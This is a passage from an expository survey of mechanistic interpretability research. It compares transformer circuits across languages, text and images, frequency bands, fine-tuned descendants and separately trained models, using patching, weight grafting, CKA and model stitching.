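At each checkpoint, they ablated the heads responsible for a step and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed to that step. Once the circuit had formed, the resulting shares were stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The same held in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. For example, the smallest model's circuit had no duplicate token heads, unlike the others.

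A stable share shows that a step still matters, but the heads could pass along different information without changing the share. Tigges and colleagues also ran this test on only one task and one model family, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### One model, two languages

Within a single model, researchers can disable exactly the same components under two conditions. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2-0.5B, using prompts like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" and their Chinese translations. English requires "walked", but the Chinese verb doesn't change.

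| Components set to zero | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three heads that copy the verb | Past-tense verbs fall 142 places in the model's ranking | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Two heads that promote the past tense | Present-tense verbs rise 83 places | The correct verb rises 5 places |
| MLPs in layers 20 to 23 | The right verb ranks first on 18% of prompts, down from 58% | It ranks first on 24%, down from about 26% |

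The English and Chinese tasks both depend on the copying heads, but only the English task depends on the late MLPs, even though their weights are the same for both. The model is much worse at the Chinese task before any intervention, which makes the comparison less reliable, but its Chinese score was still high enough for a large drop to be possible.

They also returned to indirect object identification, this time in BLOOM, a model trained on many languages. How often each head was active on the English version correlated at 0.72 with how often it was active on the Chinese version, compared with a baseline of 0.48 between the English version and the English past-tense task. Path patching and tests of individual heads then showed that most of the important heads had the same roles in both languages.

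### Swapping parts between text and images

A model that accepts both text and images can do the same task in either format, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the text circuit with the image circuit within each of three models, for five such tasks. The circuits' components were attention heads and individual MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt.

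They divided each circuit into three parts. The data part works on the list or the picture, the query part works on the question, and the answer part works on the last token, where the model produces its answer. To swap the query part, they did the following:

1. Take a text prompt.
2. Keep the data and answer parts of the text circuit, together with the query part of the image circuit.
3. Replace the output of every other component with its output on a different prompt.
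4. Measure how much of the model's normal performance remains.
5. Do the same in the other direction and average the results.

They put the results on a scale with the original circuit at the top and a random set of components of the same size at the bottom. They adjusted overlap for chance in a similar way.

| Part of the circuit | Overlap beyond chance | Performance after a swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
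| Data | Close to 0 | Falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Stays high |
| Answer | 38% | Stays high |

The query parts share few components even though they work on nearly the same words. Someone who saw only the 12% overlap would probably have concluded that the model reads the question in two different ways.

This kind of swap exchanges the list of components to keep, without moving any activations from one run to the other. The result shows that the image circuit's query components are enough for the text task, but not that they compute the same thing as the text circuit's own components. The failure of the data swap is more convincing. Image patches don't line up with words, so Nikankin and colleagues let the swapped components act at every data position. This should have made success easier, but performance still fell to the baseline.

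A further experiment supports the idea that the formats differ at the data stage. The model's representations of an image resemble those of the matching text only in later layers. Nikankin and colleagues copied these late representations back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between images and text. Doing the same with text prompts gave smaller gains in 79% of cases.

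### Moving activations between tasks

The entity-tracking study, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, did move activations. It describes two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, one for objects that the prompt describes as being in a box and one for objects put there later. Each circuit has four groups of heads, named A to D after the groups that Prakash and colleagues found in an earlier study of fine-tuning. Group D, which works in early layers and ties objects to boxes, transferred best despite its low overlap. The circuits shared the most heads in group A, which works in late layers and raises the logit of the right object.

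A second experiment helps explain how different heads can do similar work. The middle-layer heads pass group A the right object's position in the prompt. The researchers searched for the directions in the residual stream that carry this information for described objects. Patching only those directions changed the model's answers just as much for objects put in the box later, and directions found for the later objects worked equally well for the described ones. So the two circuits write this information in the same format, which we can't detect by counting shared heads.

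Almost any realistic activation might repair some of the damage from an ablation, so a successful transplant needs a control. *Artificial Unintelligence?* has a good one, tested on questions about sequences that wrap around, such as weekdays, months and musical notes (for example, which day comes two days after Wednesday). The researchers zeroed some neurons during one task and filled them with activations from another task that required either the same shift, such as two steps forward, or a different one. In Qwen2.5-7B, same-shift activations restored more of what the ablation had removed than different-shift activations did, by 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. The circuits overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.12.

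The experiment was less successful at explaining how compatible two circuits were. A continuous measure of similarity between their operations had almost no correlation (0.03) with how well a transplant worked. There were also too few valid comparisons in Llama to show whether the result holds in a second model.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

The text-and-image and entity-tracking studies each found one circuit per condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated each search so they could compare differences between conditions with differences between repeated searches. The models had to copy a token from a repeated sequence, such as completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". Four conditions each drew tokens from a different word-frequency band, and a fifth mixed all four bands. Running three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

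Most of the apparent specialisation of circuits for rare and common words was variation between searches. The average Jaccard index between the edge sets of circuits from different frequency bands ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger. But circuits from separate searches on the same band overlapped only slightly more, by 0.013 to 0.032.

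The researchers next ran each circuit on the other bands. On average, accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower than on the circuit's own band. They also started with only the edges shared by all five conditions, then added more from one condition's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the added edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. The second gain was 97% of the first, a ratio called the transfer efficiency. It was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%.

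These ratios are probably weaker evidence about band-specific edges than the paper suggests. The gain of 0.756 is the entire gap between the common edges and a full circuit, and the gain also equals the entire gap in the other four models. The added edges therefore seem to include everything outside the common core, much of which several bands share. If so, the ratios add little to the finding that whole circuits transfer well. This reading also fits a separate result: in the four larger models, edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of what the common core lacks.

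Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where the circuits for rare words weren't systematically larger, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models. This supports their explanation, but the uneven transfer means that any single pair of circuits is only approximately "interchangeable".

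In another test, they replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in a different band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted value at least 94% of the time, nearly the same rate as when both prompts came from the same band. But this worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the model may have nearly finished computing its answer, and two different mechanisms could store a finished answer in the same format. The transfer tests are therefore better evidence about how the model computes the answer.

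### Would the tests have noticed a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case in which the mechanisms differ, to check that their test doesn't always find transfer. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that start with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. After the other, it should ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table learned in training.

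Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not the table, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. This showed, before any circuit search, that the rules used different parts of the network.

The researchers then ran their usual procedure on the six models:

| Circuits compared | Jaccard index for edges | Transfer |
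| --- | --- | --- |
| Same rule, separate searches | 0.79 | Accuracy ratio of 0.999 |
| Different rules | 0.21 | Efficiency of −0.06 |

Two circuits of these sizes would have an overlap index of about 0.14 by chance, so the overlap between the circuits for the two rules was close to chance. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The control shows that the procedure can distinguish copying with attention from looking up a table in MLPs, but those mechanisms are very different. It doesn't show whether the procedure could distinguish more similar mechanisms, such as the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition. Bayat Makou and colleagues also treat each edge as either present or absent at all token positions, so they can't see whether rare and common words use an edge at different positions. For a similar reason, they can't see differences between features inside a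 component.

### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

Suppose a circuit's only connection from MLP 5 is to head 9.1. In edge-level evaluation, only head 9.1 receives MLP 5's normal output, and the other later components receive a corrupted version. In source-level evaluation, MLP 5 counts as part of the circuit, so every later component receives its normal output.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all five conditions, the largest Pythia model's accuracy was about 12%. When they kept all the outgoing connections of the same components, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. Most published studies evaluate circuits at the level of components, so the performance they attribute to a circuit may depend on connections outside it.

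A more basic problem for comparisons between circuits is that a source-level score depends only on which components send output, so two circuits with the same senders and completely different connections must get the same score. Nikankin and colleagues kept whole heads and neurons when they swapped parts between text and images, so their results are open to this objection. The random baseline makes it unlikely that any set of components would have worked, but it doesn't show that the swapped components send their output to the same places.

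### Can similar circuits do different things?

The surprising results so far all involve circuits that overlap little but do the same job. The opposite case, circuits that overlap heavily but do different jobs, is harder to document. The best evidence is in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of the same task, varying, for example, the number of people in a sentence or which box in a list the prompt asks about. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others, always within one model. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs.

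| Which circuits worked on the other version? | Pairs | Median Jaccard index for edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap doesn't distinguish the first two groups. The seven pairs in the last group overlap somewhat less. They still overlap more than the circuits for rare and common words in the largest Pythia model, which had an index of 0.37 and largely transferred. The two studies used different search methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it would be hard to find one threshold that sorted both sets correctly.

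If transfer fails in one direction, the two circuits may use different mechanisms, or one may contain everything in the other and something more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap and transfer both declined gradually as the positions moved further apart, which looks more like a changing mixture of mechanisms than an abrupt switch.

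Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can succeed on two tasks without being a single mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, an addition circuit failed on a task about objects in boxes, with a faithfulness of −0.17, and the box circuit reached only 0.12 on addition. They then searched for one circuit using an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had simply combined them. A researcher who compares two models on a varied set of prompts could likewise mistake a combination of circuits for a single mechanism in each model.

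The clearest examples of each combination are these:

| | Same function | Different function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High overlap** | Zhang and colleagues: indirect object identification in English and Chinese within BLOOM. Head activity correlates at 0.72, and most heads have the same roles. | Rai and colleagues: versions of one task whose circuits have a median overlap of 0.55, but only one of the two works on both versions. |
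| **Low overlap** | Nikankin and colleagues: the parts that read a question about text or an image. They overlap by 12% and are interchangeable. | Bayat Makou and colleagues: copying from the prompt or using a memorised table. Overlap is 0.21, and nothing transfers. |

The evidence in the top right cell is weak, because a one-way failure doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Li and Subramani's identical component lists for logic and indirect object identification would be a more striking entry, but nobody has tested whether either task's activations can replace the other's. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite another candidate, a finding by Franco and colleagues that one name mover head receives different internal signals on different prompt templates while its broad role stays the same. This finding covers only a single head, so it doesn't show whether the whole circuit works differently.

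Every entry in the table also comes from comparisons within one model. The overlap of head numbers between GPT-2 and CPM is meaningless, so the pair doesn't belong in either row. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same head numbering, so such pairs are the natural place to look for two models with matching component lists but different functions.

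## Transplants between a base model and its fine-tuned versions

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture and the same numbering of heads and neurons. A direction in the residual stream also usually represents roughly the same information in both models. A researcher can therefore move activations, weights or whole layers between the models without first working out which parts correspond.

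Transplanting part of one model into another is a more direct test than applying the same intervention to both and comparing their responses, because it shows whether the rest of the second model can use what the transplanted part produces. When a transplant between separately trained models fails, the models may still represent the same information, but in different directions. That explanation is less likely for a base model and its fine-tuned version, although fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to preserve those directions.

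### One circuit in four models

The best-known study of this kind is Prakash, Shaham and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They gave Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions prompts like "The pen is in Box X, the cup is in Box Y, the hat is in Box Z. Box X contains the", but with seven boxes. Fine-tuning on arithmetic made two of these versions much better at the task, though it isn't clear why.

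The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, each at a particular token position. They then kept the same 72 heads and all the MLPs intact in all four models, and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
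| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost no answers right, so these heads clearly matter in all four models. The shares in the last column are lower if we count only the performance that fine-tuning added. Goat-7B gained 16 percentage points over the base model, and the 72 heads account for 7 of them. The test also keeps all of each head's outgoing connections, so it couldn't detect the kind of rewiring that Wang, Hu and colleagues found by counting edges.

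A matched intervention then tested what information the heads pass on. It replaced the outputs of a group of heads on the prompt about Box X with their outputs on "The key is in Box A, the egg is in Box B, the map is in Box C. Box C contains the". If the group passes on the object itself, the answer should change from "pen" to "map". If it passes on the object's place in the list, the answer should be "hat", the third object in the original prompt. A similar test with another pair of prompts checked whether the group passes on the box's label.

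In Llama-7B, the 40 heads that write the answer (group A) passed on the object, while most of the heads in groups B and C, which work earlier, passed on its position in the list. Prakash and colleagues ran the same patches on the same heads in the fine-tuned models and found that each group passed on the same information as in Llama-7B. The patched answers would have differed if fine-tuning had made group B pass on the object instead, so this result is much better evidence for a shared algorithm than the 72-head list. The result covers only three of the four groups because none of the tests affected the five heads in group D, which the researchers described from their attention patterns.

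In their last experiment, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching to find which step fine-tuning had improved. They ran both models on the same prompt and replaced a component's output in one with the corresponding output from the other. When Llama-7B received the outputs of the fine-tuned models' answer-fetching heads, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned models' level. Patching in the outputs of the group B heads, which send the position to group A, produced a smaller but still substantial gain. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced a mechanism the base model already had.

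The rest of Llama-7B could use the transplanted activations without any adjustment, which is good evidence that the models share coordinates. It is weaker evidence about where the improvement happened. The answer-fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their output reflects any improvement in earlier steps, and patching them would probably have raised the accuracy whichever step fine-tuning had changed. The gain from group B suggests that at least some of the improvement comes earlier in the circuit. Patching on the same input also can't reveal a difference in how two models use a value that is the same in both, as P and R illustrated.

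The researchers also searched for a circuit in Goat-7B from scratch and found 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72. The Jaccard index between the two circuits is only 0.28, even though their corresponding groups of heads have the same roles. Prakash and colleagues infer that fine-tuning added components to the circuit, but this is uncertain. Much of the difference in size may come from their choice to start with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B before pruning. Many of the extra heads also seem to have been useful for the task before the arithmetic training, since the original Llama-7B reached 77% accuracy with only Goat's 175 heads kept, compared with 66% with only its own 72.

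These results come from one task and one base model, and Prakash and colleagues say that studies of more tasks and base models are needed to show whether the results are typical.

### Do new late layers need new early layers?

Prakash and colleagues moved activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model. They didn't test whether a fine-tuned model's later layers would work on activations from the base model's earlier layers. Zhou (2026) tests this with whole stacks of layers in *Same Targets, Different Computation*.

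The method cuts both models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. For each one, Zhou measures a margin Y, the logit of the token that the fine-tuned model prefers minus the logit of the token that the base model prefers. With released models, the measurement is at the first point in a text where the two models choose different tokens. Writing B for base and D for the fine-tuned descendant, with the early layers first:

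Δ_B = Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)
Δ_D = Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)
C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Δ_B is the effect of installing the new late layers after the base model's early layers, and Δ_D is the effect of installing them after the fine-tuned early layers. C is the difference between the two. Here are invented margins for two fine-tuned models, F and G:

| Early layers | Late layers | Margin for F | Margin for G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
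| Base | Base | −2 | −2 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | −1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 3 | 3 |

Δ_D is 3 − 0 = 3 in both models, so a researcher who tested the late layers only inside the fine-tuned model would get the same result for F and G. But Δ_B is 1 for F and 3 for G, so C is 2 for F and 0 for G. G's late layers have their full effect on the base model's activations, while F's lose two thirds of theirs. Only the second row of the table distinguishes the two models, and measuring it takes one more run.

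C equals Y(D, D) − Y(D, B) − Y(B, D) + Y(B, B), which stays the same if the early and late layers swap roles. A positive C therefore also means that the new early layers do more when the new late layers follow them. It shows that the two halves depend on each other, but not which components are responsible.

OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, is close to G. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.43 logits after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after its own. C was −0.15, and the confidence interval included zero. The large change in the late layers therefore works about as well without the early layers that trained alongside it.

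Other descendants of the same base model are more like F. Zhou ran seven of them on the same 1,400 prompts, with the cut at layer 19 of 32:

| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | C, in logits |
| --- | --- |
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | +1.39 |
| Llama Instruct | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
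| Tulu, final version | +2.20 |

The Tulu models are successive stages of one training process, so they aren't independent cases. Still, "layers 19 to 31" refers to corresponding blocks in all seven models, and those blocks differ a lot in how much they depend on the earlier layers.

The same pattern appeared in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. On average, the instruction-tuned model's late layers added 0.76 logits when run after the base model's early layers and 2.44 when run after its own. They made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases with the base model's early layers and in 51% with its own.

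Further training doesn't always produce this dependence. Zhou continued training Llama-3.1-8B on code in one run and on biomedical text in another. Both models got better at predicting text in their domain, but C was close to zero on the common prompts. On biomedical prompts, C reached +0.28 for the biomedical model, so the result depends partly on the choice of prompts.

### The same answers from two kinds of instruction

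The released models differ in their data, training methods and history, so the comparison can't show what causes a high C. Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each learned to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, or with the characters reversed. One version of the training data specified the format with an ordinary instruction, and the other used an invented code such as "::DAX::". The problems, target responses and training settings were the same, and all the resulting models used the right format at least 99.8% of the time.

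| Base model | Training run | C with ordinary instructions | C with invented codes | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The average difference was +5.56 logits for Qwen and +4.18 for Llama, and it was positive in every run. Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already triggers the right format in the base model's early layers, but new early layers have to learn what an invented code means.

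The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% intervals are wide, from 3.07 to 9.47 for Qwen and from 2.11 to 6.70 for Llama. Zhou also had to change the comparison token during the analysis, because the original rule usually chose different tokens for the two versions. Measured by the target token's logit alone, the effect is +4.13 for Llama but only +2.15 for Qwen, whose interval starts just above zero.

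The negative values for Llama mean that the new late layers had a larger effect after the base model's early layers than after their own. This may be because each half of the fine-tuned model could produce much of the response alone, which left less for the other half to add. Invented codes produced a higher C, but not reliably a positive one.

This experiment is close to the case that was missing from the comparisons within single models. The two versions start from the same weights and learn the same responses, and the same late layers contribute to both, but these layers depend on the earlier ones to different degrees. The experiment is weaker evidence that the versions use different algorithms, because they receive different prompts and a code with no prior meaning needs some extra processing. Once they have identified the format, both versions may write the JSON in the same way.

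Several checks make a technical error unlikely. Patching a model's own activations back into it reproduced its normal output exactly. For the five instruction-tuned pairs, Zhou also fitted a rotation to align each base model's residual stream with its descendant's. This barely changed the average C on new prompts (from 1.609 to 1.615), so a simple mismatch of coordinates can't explain the result. C stayed positive in all five pairs wherever Zhou cut the models, from 40% of the way through to the last layer, where the average fell to 0.34.

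The figures for the released models describe single tokens at points where two models disagree, and where the effect is unusually large. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56% as large. These tokens can affect the final answer. When Zhou made two fine-tuned models use the base model's token at one such point in a maths problem, their accuracy fell by about three percentage points. But that experiment used ordinary models rather than hybrids, and Zhou didn't generate whole answers with the hybrids.

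### Toxic neurons that stop firing

In the examples so far, fine-tuning made a model better at something. Training can also stop a model from doing something, but the components that produced the behavior may remain.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-2 medium using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Training on about 6,000 pairs of non-toxic and toxic text lowered the model's average toxicity score on a set of difficult prompts from 0.45 to 0.21.

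Each neuron in an MLP has a key vector, which determines when it fires, and a value vector, which determines what it writes to the residual stream. Before the preference training, Lee and colleagues identified the 128 neurons whose value vectors point most strongly in a direction associated with toxic text. The training barely changed these vectors. Afterwards, every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that the direction is identical.

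The input to these neurons had changed. The residual stream had shifted so that it matched their key vectors less well, and the neurons fired less. Of the four ways a block's use can differ, this is the one in which the block receives a different x. Someone comparing the two models by what their neurons write would find the same toxic neurons in both and miss the change.

The shift in the residual stream comes from tiny changes to many earlier neurons, most of which are inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative activation. If training moves such a neuron's value vector slightly in one direction, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream therefore shifts slightly in the opposite direction. Thousands of these small shifts can add up to a substantial one without any weight changing much.

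The recorded activations show that the toxic neurons became quieter, but not that this made the model less toxic. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether it did. They set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in the original model to their average activations in the preference-trained model. If quieter neurons explained the whole effect, this would have reduced toxicity as much as the training did.

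| Model | Share of the reduction from patching 256 toxic neurons |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

Yang and colleagues found that the rest of the effect was spread over all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them wrote less in the toxic direction after training, and the others wrote more. Patching every neuron in the first group reproduced between 85% and 121% of the reduction, depending on the model. These high percentages are less surprising given that the researchers patched only the neurons that had moved in the helpful direction. The result still shows that widely distributed changes are enough to produce the effect.

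Both studies found that preference training makes only small changes to the weights and spreads them widely, but they differ on how much of the effect passes through the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues' explanation works best in the model they studied, where it accounts for only about a quarter of the reduction. Yang and colleagues don't dispute that the toxic neurons remain after training.

### Where a change appears and where it originates

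Copying the toxic neurons' activations from the trained model into the original had some effect, but this doesn't test the same thing as copying their weights. Those weights had hardly changed, so copying only them would probably have had very little effect.

Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weights of MLP 5, and MLP 5 affects the answer only through MLP 20. Here is what happens when a researcher copies one thing at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model:

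| What the researcher copies | From MLP 5 | From MLP 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its output | New behaviour | New behaviour |
| Its weights | New behaviour | Base model's behaviour |

Copying weights identifies only MLP 5, where training made the change, while copying outputs also identifies components the change passes through, such as MLP 20. Like MLP 20, the answer-fetching heads in Goat-7B could be passing on a change made elsewhere. Prakash and colleagues copied only outputs, so their result can't show how much of the improvement comes from those heads' own weights.

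*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) proves part of this in general. If fine-tuning changes only certain components, copying the outputs of all of them reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. But the effects of single components don't add up. In the example, MLP 5 and MLP 20 each restore 100% of the new behaviour. Asiaee also fine-tuned every weight of Pythia-410M on three tasks. On two of them, copying the outputs of only five components recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the likelihood of the right answers. However, when Asiaee trained small adapters with equal numbers of parameters in different places, their performance depended on more than their location. The components that carry an improvement are therefore not always the best ones to train.

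In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of transplant on the same models. They looked for the components that make an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B follow instructions such as writing in capital letters. They scored each transplant by how far it moved the base model's residual stream towards the direction associated with following the instruction. Copying outputs mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly picked out neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two lists.

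Sun and colleagues interpret this to mean that the early neurons store what the model learned in training, and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. Ablation partly supports this. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it, whereas removing or restoring the early neurons had large effects. The researchers also traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads, and on average 35% of those neurons were on the list from weight patching. Some overlap was likely anyway, because both neuron rankings depend on how much training changed each neuron's weights.

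Researchers can also swap weights at only some token positions. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then used the fine-tuned weights at chosen positions and the original weights everywhere else. Unlike overwriting an activation, swapping weights keeps the information that has already reached a given point and changes only what the model does with it.

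Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly the full performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. Nief and colleagues conclude that a model can use two pathways. It can add the new fact to its representation of the actor as it processes the name, or it can recall the fact just before it answers. In some cases either pathway alone was enough. The second was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so models that learn the same facts can retrieve them in different ways.

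These experiments used mostly artificial facts and fairly small models, and an answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most likely tokens. Some mixed models predicted common words like "the" instead, so a low score doesn't always mean the fact was missing.

Weight transplants can miss changes made by fine-tuning. A late component given fine-tuned weights still receives the base model's activations, and Zhou found that fine-tuned late layers often lose much of their effect when they do. If copying a component's weights changes nothing, fine-tuning may have left that component alone, or its new weights may work only together with changes elsewhere. Copying the weights of both halves of the model, separately and together, would distinguish these cases, as Zhou's four combinations do.

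Exchanging layers and exchanging activations can also give different locations for a single change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and found that post-training made their answers less accurate on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, exchanging layers traced the change to weights in the early layers. Exchanging activations from the middle of the network onwards traced it to the tokens after the text, where the question appears, rather than to the tokens of the text itself.

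## Comparing models trained separately: stitching and learned alignment

Researchers can copy activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version because the two usually share coordinates, but models trained from separate random starts don't. Suppose model A represents Paris as (1, 0) and Rome as (0, 1), while model B does the reverse. If B otherwise works exactly like A, the two have the same mechanism, but copying A's activation for Paris into B makes B output "Rome". Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number often differs between models, so a direct copy is usually meaningless or impossible. Position labels don't help either, so researchers use measures that don't depend on coordinates or learn a translation from one model's activations to the other's.

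### Similarity between activations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares the distances between activations instead of the activations themselves. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, applies it to neural networks roughly as follows:

1. Run both models on the same inputs and save an activation vector for each input.
2. For each model, make a table of how much every pair of vectors differs (1 minus their cosine similarity).
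3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from tables of similarities, K for one model and L for the other. It subtracts the row and column averages from each table, which gives K′ and L′, and then calculates

CKA = Σ K′ᵢⱼL′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K′ᵢⱼ² · Σ L′ᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the centred tables are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating a model's activations changes neither measure, even if the rotation swaps the codes for Paris and Rome.

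Neither calculation involves the later layers, so neither can show whether a model uses the variation being compared. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, (10u, s) in model A and (10u, t) in model B, where u, s and t are unrelated and vary equally. If the later layers use only the second number, the models share nothing that they use. But CKA with dot products as the similarity is about 0.9999, because the large, unused number dominates both tables. If the models instead share the number they use and differ in the one they ignore, CKA is about 0.0001. Block M has identical activations in toy models P and R, so they would get a perfect score on either measure.

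Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for similarities among 14 language models that the models don't use. The models' representations shared information about whether an answer would be correct, but removing it changed only 1.5% of predictions. That figure is unreliable because only 5 of the 800 problems were solved by all 14 models. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, removal changed 5.5% of predictions. The shared information therefore seems to have a small effect.

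### Stitching two models together

Model stitching tests whether one model's later layers can work with another model's activations:

1. Choose a layer in each of two trained models, A and B, and freeze all their weights.
2. Run A up to its chosen layer and save the activation h.
3. Apply a map T, and feed T(h) into the remaining layers of B.
4. Train only T, usually to make the combined model give the right answers.
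5. Compare the combined model's accuracy on new inputs with B's own.

T is normally a simple map, such as T(h) = Wh + c, so that it can translate between the models but can't do much of the task itself.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it in 2021 as a way to compare representations. According to *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025), researchers often took a successful stitch to mean that two models capture similar information. Bansal and colleagues argued that stitching would fail for networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations.

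Stitching also works between some language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained T to reproduce the second model's activations, without training it on the answers. GPT-2 small has a prediction loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77 (lower is better). Feeding small's activations into medium's later layers gave 3.08, almost the same as small alone. Medium's later layers could evidently use what small had computed, but they didn't compensate for its weaker early layers. Feeding medium's activations into small's later layers gave 3.35, worse than either model alone.

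An early result suggested that successful stitches might be too easy to find. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu, 2022) reported high accuracy even when a late layer of one image classifier was connected to a much earlier layer of another. This should have failed if stitching only worked between layers at the same stage of a shared computation.

### Colours, bird songs and random noise

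Smith and colleagues tested stitching on networks that they knew had learned different things. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, so a network could identify the digit from either its shape or the colour. One network had learned only from shape and another only from plain patches of colour. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

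The colour network might still have passed on information about shape that it didn't use itself. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested T on plain colour patches, with a receiving network that had only seen grey digits. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99% for the receiving network on grey digits. T had learned to turn each colour into an activation that the later layers classify as a particular digit.

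Other combinations worked too:

- A network trained on photographs, stitched into the last layer of one trained to recognise bird songs, sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy. The bird-song network was 78% accurate on its own task.
- Random vectors, grouped into one cluster per class, worked as well as a real network's activations when fed into the digit classifier.
- A digit classifier stitched to itself could learn to label every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9 and so on, especially in later layers.

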